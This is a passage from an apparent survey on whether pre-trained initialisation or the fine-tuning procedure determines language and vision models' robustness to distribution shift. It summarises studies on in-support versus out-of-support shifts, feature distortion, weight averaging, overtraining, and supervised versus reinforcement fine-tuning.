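The way fine-tuning changes the advantage of larger models is harder to reconcile with the view. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model ten times as large as another was better by 0.062 on the source and 0.118 on the new experiments. After fine-tuning, it was better by only 0.014 on the source but still by 0.104 on the new experiments. For Llama, the advantage fell from 0.177 to 0.026 on the source, but only from 0.204 to 0.172 on the new experiments. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between starting points on the source but little of it on the new experiments.

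The largest Qwen model without fine-tuning is an extreme example. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat it on the source domain, but only three beat it on the new experiments. Like the zero-shot models in question answering, it did far better on the target than expected from its source score.

All fourteen models used low-rank adapters, which might preserve more of the starting point than full fine-tuning would. Comparing adapters of different sizes could also provide a sharper test of this view. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.513 on the source with a large adapter (rank 64), and the largest scored 0.516 with a small one (rank 4). If source performance predicts the rest, these two models should do about equally well on the new experiments, even though one is 23 times the size of the other. Oh and Gobet report scores on the new experiments only for rank-16 adapters, so this prediction can't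 be checked against the scores they report.

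## The view that the answer depends on the kind of shift

A classifier fine-tuned on book reviews can fail on airline reviews because they mention things it has never had to interpret, such as lost luggage. It can also fail because it learned a misleading rule from the book reviews. If most of the long book reviews were favourable, for example, the classifier may treat length as a sign of praise and misjudge a long complaint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training can help with unfamiliar content but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

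Proponents of this view divide shifts into two kinds. In an in-support shift, every target input could reasonably have come from the source distribution. A firm that fine-tuned a model on book reviews would face one if it received a new batch in which long reviews were no longer mostly favourable. In an out-of-support shift, some target inputs, such as complaints about luggage, could not have come from the source. On this view, a better initialisation can raise effective robustness on the luggage complaints but not on the new book reviews.

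### A theorem about logistic regression

The argument starts from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Each input is a vector x, and the classifier multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A positive score means "favourable". The labels y are +1 or −1, and training minimises the loss

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x)))

where the sum runs over the training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W that is smaller than the whole space, so the data lack certain kinds of variation. They also assume that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can label perfectly. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then converges to

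final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W)

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data. The proof takes three steps.

1. The gradient of the loss is −Σ yx / (1 + exp(y(w·x))), which is a weighted sum of training inputs. Each training step therefore changes the weights only within W.
2. The part of the initial weights perpendicular to W never changes. It has no effect on the training scores either, because its product with every training input is zero.
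3. Within W, the loss is strictly convex, since any change to the weights there alters the score of at least one training example. It therefore has only one minimum in W, which is w*, and gradient descent reaches it from any start.

Suppose the firm describes each review by two numbers, a constant 1 and the number of times it mentions luggage. No book review mentions luggage, so each one is (1, 0), and three in four are favourable. The loss is lowest when the first weight, w₁, satisfies 3/(1 + e^w₁) = e^w₁/(1 + e^w₁), which gives e^w₁ = 3. Training therefore moves w₁ to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, whatever its initial value. The second weight multiplies zero in every training example, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its initial value.

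An airline review that mentions luggage twice is represented as (1, 2). If the second weight started at 0, the review's score is 1.10, which gives a 75% probability that it is favourable. If the weight started at −1, the score is 1.10 − 2 = −0.90 and the probability is 29%, so the classifier predicts that the review is unfavourable. Both classifiers give every book review a score of 1.10, so no test on book reviews could distinguish them.

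If the next batch of book reviews is mostly unfavourable, the initialisation doesn't affect the model's score or which mistakes it makes, because those reviews are still (1, 0).

Under the theorem, pre-training can also do harm. If it had set the luggage weight to +1, perhaps because the corpus contained many suitcase advertisements, the complaint would score 3.10 and the classifier would assign a 96% probability to praise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an image model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, was still sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. *LEVI* (2024) adds that a fine-tuned model can combine misleading features from pre-training and fine-tuning, because fine-tuning cannot remove the influence of a feature that its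 data never involve.

### Experiments with images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea only on images. They fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured how far above it 55 pre-trained models lay after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their effective robustness is therefore an advantage over training from scratch, not over other pre-trained models.

The result depended heavily on the test set. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no pre-trained model was more than 1.80 points above the baseline, although the largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some pre-trained models were far above the baseline.

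These two targets differ in many ways, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also constructed four shifts by altering ImageNet photographs.

| Shift | Source images | Target images | Kind | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | Half of the classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | In-support | Close to zero |
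| New tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The pattern held for two pre-trained models and several fine-tuning methods. The misleading tint and the new tint make a particularly good comparison because they share the same target images and differ only in their source images.

The rule had two exceptions. Pre-training gave some effective robustness when 90% of the source images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with other tints were so rare in this case that the shift was almost out-of-support. Pre-trained models also kept some robustness to the misleading tint when fine-tuning was very light, with a low learning rate or few passes over the data. This fits the theorem, in which the data determine the weights within W only once training has converged.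 But the lightly tuned models were generally less accurate on both source and target.

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source images from target images and used its output to estimate how likely each image was under each distribution:

p(x | source) / p(x | target) = [p(source | x) / p(target | x)] · [p(target) / p(source)]

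They counted an image as out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2. With equal numbers of source and target images, that means the classifier gives the image less than a one-in-six chance of being from the source.

On sketches and on a collection of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pre-training helped much more with out-of-support images than with in-support ones. Out-of-support images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained after Cohen-Wang and colleagues matched the two groups for difficulty. The evidence on in-support images is limited, because only 162 of more than 50,000 sketches looked enough like photographs to count as in-support.

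ImageNet-V2 fits this view less well. The method marked 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pre-training gave very little effective robustness on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on ImageNet-V2 because its images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. If so, a classifier can find differences between source and target that have little to do with why models fail.

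### Pre-training combined with better data

If pre-training and de-biasing address different failures, using both should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where the target images came from later years and some regions had few source examples. They fine-tuned CLIP to handle the later years and retrained its final layer on data that gave each region equal weight. Each step raised effective robustness on the worst region, and the combination raised it most. The two steps also corrected errors on largely different images. Miller and colleagues had tested satellite images and found no such benefit from pre-training, but they used ImageNet models rather than CLIP, so the choice of pre-trained model may matter even when the kind of shift is the same.

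Another experiment replaced the biased data altogether. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a clue to hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to give each woman the opposite hair colour, which made 64 images. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour where the model is least accurate.

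A CLIP model fine-tuned on the 64 images was accurate and had high effective robustness, while the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also more robust than their accuracy would predict, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. The pre-trained model was better at applying what it had learned from images of women to images of men, which it had not seen in fine-tuning. As the view predicts, the fine-tuning data removed the bias and pre-training extended the result to new inputs.

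The firm could try something similar by asking people to rewrite a few dozen book reviews so that only the verdict changes. Nobody would have to list the misleading clues in advance. But keeping length, tone and plot details the same in a review is harder than keeping a face the same in a photograph.

### Rare counterexamples in text

The closest test of this view with language models seems at first to contradict it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on two tasks whose training data contain a misleading cue. In MNLI, when two sentences share many words, the first usually implies the second, but this cue misleads on HANS. In a dataset of question pairs from Quora, questions made up of the same words usually mean the same thing, but the challenge set PAWS includes pairs that don't,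 such as "Is Paris bigger than Rome?" and "Is Rome bigger than Paris?"

| Starting point | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base with random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points, averaged over five seeds, so it apparently helped with a bias in the fine-tuning data. The averaging matters because HANS scores vary a lot between fine-tuning runs. On PAWS, pre-training made little difference or lowered the score.

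Tu and colleagues explain the gain on HANS by a small number of counterexamples in MNLI. Of its 393,000 training pairs, 727 break the rule completely, because the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. When they removed the pairs that most clearly broke the rule, accuracy on HANS fell. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. They conclude that pre-trained models are better at learning from rare counterexamples but still need them.

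The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, but these are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples from the challenge sets, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, which comes from a few sentence templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with almost 12,000 examples. Fine-tuning BERT on related datasets alongside the Quora data raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data eliminated most of this gain, lowering the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

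*Learning Which Features Matter* gives more controlled evidence that pre-training changes how many counterexamples a model needs to adopt a grammatical rule over a surface one. In some runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous fine-tuning sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pre-trained on more data generally needed fewer of these sentences. The published RoBERTa, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, needed few or none.

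Tu and colleagues write that pre-training does not enable "extrapolation", while Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that it helps specifically with extrapolation. They disagree partly because they use the word differently. Tu and colleagues use it to mean handling a pattern with no examples in the fine-tuning data, so they do not count learning from 727 examples as extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard patterns this rare as close to out-of-support, like the uncommon tints in their experiment with a 90% bias, and so expect pre-training to help somewhat.

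This reconciliation makes the view harder to test, because we have no way to tell in advance how rare a pattern must be before it counts as new. It also leaves the difficulty that pre-training stopped helping once the counterexamples were removed, when the HANS pairs were about as far outside the source data as they can be.

The worked example suggests an explanation. The luggage weight flipped the prediction only because its contribution of −2 outweighed the 1.10 that the classifier had learned from the book data. A HANS pair likewise combines an unfamiliar construction with a familiar cue, the shared words. If nothing in the training data contradicts the cue, fine-tuning can keep raising its weight until the pre-trained knowledge of grammar no longer outweighs it. A bias in the source data can therefore cause errors even on new kinds of input, and a good pre-trained initialisation may not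 be enough to prevent them.

### Other biases in text

More direct support comes from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons more often when the original biography used "he" than when it used "she". They measured this gap for 28 occupations, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.93, although pre-training raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3%. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, they measured how often models wrongly flagged harmless mentions of groups such as gay people. The correlation there was 0.64, so the initialisation seems to have mattered more. In both tasks, statistics of the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than measures of bias in the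 pre-trained model did.

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for sentiment analysis in Bengali. Some fine-tuning datasets produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality whichever pre-trained model the researchers used. With other datasets, the direction of the bias depended partly on the model.

But simple corrections to the data may not be enough. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the pre-trained model's gaps hardly changed. They point out that this does not change the contexts in which words appear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise found that editing hair colour worked better than balancing the groups in CelebA. Changing the associations in the fine-tuning data sometimes affected models without pre-training, so pre-training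 may make some biases harder to remove even if it does not cause them.

Other evidence suggests that the starting weights have some influence on bias. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model with a penalty on bias, then gave it a new head and fine-tuned it on another task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues, who cite this work, accept that such an intermediate stage can reduce bias in later tasks. Chiang's *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why ordinary pre-training might help when the misleading clue is a single word. A model that has learned to guess hidden words can estimate from context how likely that word is, and Chiang shows that this estimate is at least as informative as the word and at least as simple to learn from. The argument does not cover clues such as length or word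 overlap.

Larger pre-trained models can also do better on the groups that a bias harms. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on MNLI, where a negation in the second sentence is a misleading sign of contradiction. Worst-group accuracy rose considerably with size. On CivilComments, a set of online comments with almost eight times as many examples in one class as in the other, larger models helped only with suitable class balancing. Without balancing, size made no difference or did harm. These results count against a strict reading of the rule, but not decisively, because a larger model may also be more accurate on average, and its worst group could then improve without any gain in effective robustness.

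De-biasing methods can raise worst-group accuracy without a better pre-trained initialisation. According to *Let Samples Speak* (2025), ordinarily fine-tuned models averaged 92.3% accuracy on CivilComments but 57.1% on the worst group. Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.9% and lowered the average to 88.9%. It needs labels for each training example's group, which the model's developers would not have for a bias they did not know about.

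### Biased data and newer language models

Newer and much larger models still pick up biases from their fine-tuning data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on financial advice from a right-leaning part of Reddit. The model's answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. Restricting the directions the weight updates could take reduced this drift by more than half.

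The effect of biased data also varies by task and training method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine deliberately flawed datasets. In some, the correct answers contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date, and in others they fell within an unnaturally narrow range. The flaw affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained 162 models in total, comparing ordinary supervised fine-tuning with two methods that also learn from bad answers: DPO, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO, which uses answers individually marked as good or bad.

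Raising the share of flawed examples from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy. In one arithmetic dataset, every correct answer was between 1 and 5, while the test had no such limit. At the higher share, DPO and KTO lost a little accuracy there, and supervised fine-tuning sometimes gained. Accuracy fell sharply when the preferred response to questions about a document was always that there was no answer. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than the other methods on arithmetic but better on most of the document tasks, where its accuracy was roughly 40 to 48%, compared with 30 to 34% for the others.

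We would expect the arithmetic result if a model that can already do arithmetic extends that skill beyond the range in the fine-tuning data. But every model in the study started from an instruction-trained Llama, so we cannot tell how much of this resilience came from pre-training. The study does show that the amount of bias in the data poorly predicts how much damage it does, even for models with similar starting points.

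### From linear classifiers to deep networks

In the theorem, the inputs are fixed and training changes only the weights on them. Training a deep network also changes its internal features, and the view that fine-tuning determines robustness rests largely on the damage these changes can do.

Under some conditions, however, fine-tuning a network does resemble training a linear classifier. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied when a network's output f follows the approximation

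f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the set of pre-trained weights and θ the set of current ones. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which measures how the output for x responds to each weight, then takes the place of the input vector. In tests on 14 language tasks, this often described fine-tuning well when the model answered by filling in a word in a prompt. It did not work well for models with a new head, which is how the firm would normally build its classifier.

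Even where the approximation holds, the theorem applies only partly. The gradients depend on the pre-trained weights, so the same book review would have different gradient vectors in BERT and RoBERTa, and the two models could learn different rules from the same data. BERT-Base also has 110 million weights, so the gradient vectors from a few thousand reviews span only a tiny part of the possible space. The gradient for an ordinary new book review would probably lie partly outside that span, so the initialisation could affect in-support inputs too.

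The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately and can move the weights outside W. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, would gradually erase the part of the initialisation that training leaves unchanged in the theorem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both Adam and weight decay in most of their experiments. The theorem is therefore better as an illustration of the idea than as a guarantee about networks, and the case for the view depends mainly on the experiments.

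### What counts as new in a text

The rule is useful only if we can tell whether a target input could have come from the source. A photograph taken at night is clearly new to a model that has seen only daytime photographs. This is harder to tell with text, because almost any sentence could appear in a book review. For example, a review of a travel memoir could mention lost luggage.

The firm could train a classifier to separate book reviews from airline reviews, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with images. The classifier could probably tell them apart almost every time by words such as "flight" and "chapter", and so would mark nearly every airline review as out-of-support. But many airline reviews express their verdict in words just as common in book reviews, such as "terrible" or "loved it". As with ImageNet-V2, the difference the classifier finds may not be the one that causes mistakes.

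New combinations of familiar words are also hard to classify as one kind of shift. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that many misleading features in text are also necessary for the right answer. A negation, for example, does not always signal a contradiction, but making a model ignore negations is not a remedy, because it would then misread many sentences. Models fail when a negation appears in a construction that was rare or absent in the training data. Such a failure could count as a bias or as a lack of extrapolation, since every word may be familiar while the combination is new.

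A shift in which label the same text should get is easier to classify. The review "totally unpredictable" is probably praise for a thriller but a complaint about an airline. It could easily appear in the book data, so it is in-support. If the classifier sees only those two words and has fully learned from the book reviews that they are praise, no initialisation can prevent it from mislabelling the airline complaint, because the input contains no sign that the subject has changed.

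## The view that fine-tuning decides

Suppose the firm has a pre-trained model that handles complaints about lost luggage well. Fine-tuning it on book reviews could still make it worse at this. Some people therefore think that robustness comes from the initialisation and that fine-tuning determines how much of it remains. If they are right, the firm should worry less about which model to download and more about how it fine-tunes it, on what data and for how long.

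This would explain why the GPT models in the question-answering study lost effective robustness as they were given more labelled examples. It would also explain how models with quite different starting weights can end up on the same line after full fine-tuning. Each may start a different distance above the line, and training may bring them all down to it.

### Robustness that appears and then vanishes

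In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) observed this in image classifiers. They measured effective robustness after every pass over the fine-tuning data instead of only at the end. Some models were pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Others were pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

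In both cases, effective robustness rose and then fell during fine-tuning. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. Models that started from random weights never had much of it.

Source and target accuracy both kept rising as effective robustness fell, but target accuracy rose too slowly to stay above what the baseline predicted. The models with the best target accuracy had no effective robustness, so a firm that only wants accurate labels would gain nothing by stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks.

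Highly accurate models still have room to be robust. By the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, a model with 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should score about 92% on CIFAR-10.1, so a robust model could beat the baseline by up to about eight points.

The starting weights did affect the height of the peak, which was higher for larger models and for larger, more varied pre-training sets. Adding a round of training on the standard ImageNet classes, between pre-training on a bigger version of ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, lowered the peak by about one point. Near the peak, the best model also correctly classified about 10% of the images that every standard ImageNet model got wrong, so it had evidently learned something in pre-training that the others had not.

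Some robustness remained on other test sets. A model that ended on the baseline for ImageNet-V2 was still above it for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and for ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and the like. Unlike ImageNet-V2, these two test sets do not closely resemble the fine-tuning data, so the result also fits the view that the kind of shift matters.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the robustness, and none worked. In one, they mixed ImageNet pictures into the CIFAR-10 training. A small network's accuracy on ImageNet then fell from 69% to only 63%, rather than to 39%, but the network was no more robust. Robustness also rose and fell in much the same way when they trained only the final layer. This counts against any explanation based on damage to the network's features, because training only the final layer leaves those features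 unchanged.

### How a random head can distort features

The best-known explanation nevertheless does involve such damage. It comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analyse a simple network with the output

f(x) = v · Bx

where the matrix B turns the input x into features and the vector v is the head. Pre-training supplies B, while v starts at random or at zero. If the network's error on a training example is e = y − f(x), one step of gradient descent adds a multiple of e·v·xᵀ to B and a multiple of e·Bx to v.

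Fine-tuning updates B using only the training inputs, so B's response to anything absent from them stays the same. The logistic regression theorem in the previous section relies on a similar fact, which there protected what pre-training had learned. Here it causes a problem because the head changes at the same time, and the head applies to every input.

Suppose, for example, that x₁ measures praise in general words such as "wonderful", and x₂ measures praise in airline terms such as "smooth landing". Each unit of either adds 2 to the correct score. The network has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. These weights are ideal because a head of v = 2 would make every score correct. The book reviews contain only general praise, so x₂ = 0 in all of them.

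1. The head starts at v = 0, so a book review with one unit of praise scores 0 instead of 2.
2. Training raises v. Once v is above zero, training also raises b₁, because either change brings the score closer to 2. It never changes b₂.
3. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 2, which happens at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60.
4. An airline review with one unit of airline praise now scores 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 instead of 2.

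Every book review gets the right score, so the firm sees nothing wrong. Stopping training early would not help, because v approaches 1.25 from below and the airline score is best at the end.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network. If the firm freezes b₁ and b₂ and trains only the head, v goes to 2 and both kinds of review get the right score. The firm can then unfreeze the network and continue training, but in this example nothing more would change, because no error is left.

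Their theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose the pre-trained features are good and the target contains directions that the source lacks. To score those directions correctly, the head must come close to its ideal value. But the head and the source features change together, so moving the head that far also moves the source features away from where they should be. At every point in training, the network therefore gets either the source or the new directions wrong. The minimum error grows with the head's initial distance from its ideal value. The theorem also shows that if the pre-trained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on the source domain because it can correct them.

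Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten image shifts, using CLIP and other strong pre-trained models.

| Method | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

About a third of the gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where models trained on sketches had to recognise photographs, paintings and clip art. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% there and linear probing 79.7%. Across the other nine shifts, the gap averages five points. The gap remained even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to choose when to stop training.

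The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that training the head first helps. In the simple network, fine-tuning does not change the features for new directions at all. In a real network fine-tuned on pictures of animals, the features of target images moved almost as far as those of source images, by an average of 0.0167 compared with 0.0188. Training the head first reduced both to about 0.001. This suggests that a good head helps by keeping all the features in place, and that the unequal movement in the theory may account for only a small part of the benefit.

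A new head on BERT is also randomly initialised, so the same problem could arise with text. This would fit the extra robustness of models that kept their original output layer, though the theory does not obviously predict that this advantage fades with more training examples.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Another remedy lets fine-tuning run its course and then undoes half of it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight of the original model with the same weight after fine-tuning:

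new weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · fine-tuned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The recommended value is α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target distribution.

The original model must already be able to do the task. CLIP can, because it compares an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", and the vectors for these captions serve as its final layer. Without fine-tuning, a large version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted test sets. Training a new final layer on ImageNet raised the ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%. As in Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, robustness fell even though the features were frozen.

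Averaging raised accuracy under shift by four to six points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including shifts in satellite and wildlife photographs, it raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered accuracy on the source distribution by at most 0.3 points.

Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the original model's weights and the fine-tuned model's. This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a result no better than a network with random weights. The fine-tuned model, however, was trained starting from the original. When only the final layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores, which helps because the models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues regard it as an open problem why averaging also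 works when the whole network has been fine-tuned.

They also found that small changes to settings such as the learning rate could greatly change a fine-tuned model's robustness, and that source accuracy did not predict which settings were best. This is good evidence for the view, because the starting weights were the same each time.

The firm could not apply the method directly to BERT with a new head, because the original BERT has no trained head to average with. The firm could first train a head on the frozen network and use that as the starting point, or phrase the task as text so that the pre-trained model can produce an answer before fine-tuning.

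### When full fine-tuning does better

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that linear probing, the method that changes the model least, did worst under distribution shift. If fine-tuning mainly destroyed robustness, it should have done best. They took a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures, fine-tuned it on each of DomainNet's six domains in turn using seven methods, and tested each resulting model on the domains it had not seen. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy, 73%, and linear probing the lowest, 61%. Low-rank adapters and the other light methods did about as well as full fine-tuning.

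Target accuracy also rose with source accuracy and then levelled off, declining only slightly at the end. In one typical case, however, resistance to adversarial inputs rose to about 25% early in training and then fell to about 10%. Advice on preserving one kind of robustness may therefore not help with the other.

Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet, and linear probing won by 24 points in their experiments. They fine-tuned on about 20,000 sketches from a reduced version of the dataset, while Li and colleagues used the full collection of more than half a million images. The networks and pre-training data also differed. ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, so its features may be a poor basis for recognising quick drawings and infographics, and linear probing leaves those features unchanged.

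Kumar and colleagues' own theory is consistent with this. Under it, linear probing beats full fine-tuning only if the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large, and they tested both conditions. When they started from an older and weaker model, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on new kinds of animal by 71% to 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small, full fine-tuning won by 92.3% to 82.7%.

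The best method therefore depends on the initialisation, which weakens the view that puts the method first. To judge in advance whether its model's features are good enough, the firm could check whether linear probing nearly matches full fine-tuning on held-out book reviews, but this kind of check would have been misleading for Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. For those models, linear probing was 5.5 points behind full fine-tuning on the source data but 2.7 points ahead on STL, a more distant set of photographs.

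### Longer pre-training and fragile weights

The starting weights can also determine how much damage a given amount of fine-tuning does. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned published checkpoints from many stages of the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, and chose the learning rate that gave each checkpoint its best score on following instructions.

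Springer and colleagues found that more pre-training always helped before fine-tuning but can hurt performance afterwards, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed no better than a checkpoint pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

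These checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as token count. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Extra pre-training still improved the noisy models' predictions at first, but eventually made them worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise. A lower rate delayed the harm but could also leave the model less able to learn the new task.

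When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to handle images, its scores on the image task kept improving with longer pre-training, but its scores on some unrelated text tasks fell. A developer who tested only the image task would have missed the decline.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have trained long enough for its size. The smaller model began to degrade after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, while the larger one had seen only about 430 per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is much closer to the smaller model's threshold. But nobody has shown that the threshold depends on this ratio, so we cannot say whether models like Llama-3-8B are at risk.

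The harm also depends on how fine-tuning begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints with a gradual change from one training objective to the other:

loss = (1 − α) · pre-training loss + α · fine-tuning loss

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of training, and then fine-tuning continues as usual. The experiments used Anthropic-HH and Tulu-v1, another instruction dataset, with three seeds for each setting.

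With the usual abrupt switch to fine-tuning, performance fell as pre-training grew longer, as Springer and colleagues had found. With the gradual switch, it held steady or improved, and the best result on Tulu-v1 came from the checkpoint with the most pre-training. Mixing in a constant share of pre-training text throughout fine-tuning also helped. So the extra pre-training had made the weights easier to damage with an abrupt start, but had not damaged them itself.

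In Andreassen and colleagues' experiment, mixing in old data did not help effective robustness. This is compatible with Patil and colleagues' result, because they measured scores on general tasks. Those scores are more like ImageNet accuracy, which the earlier mixture did preserve. The firm would also need some of the original pre-training text to use either method. OLMo's is public, but most developers do not publish theirs.

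### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The largest recent debate about fine-tuning methods is over reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The instructions always included the current rule. The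 table gives the scores under the new rules. For navigation, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The third row strikingly illustrates this view. The model could already navigate with "left" and "right", and supervised fine-tuning on "north" and "south" almost eliminated that ability. The starting point also mattered for reinforcement learning, because Chu and colleagues first had to give the model some supervised fine-tuning so that its answers had a usable format.

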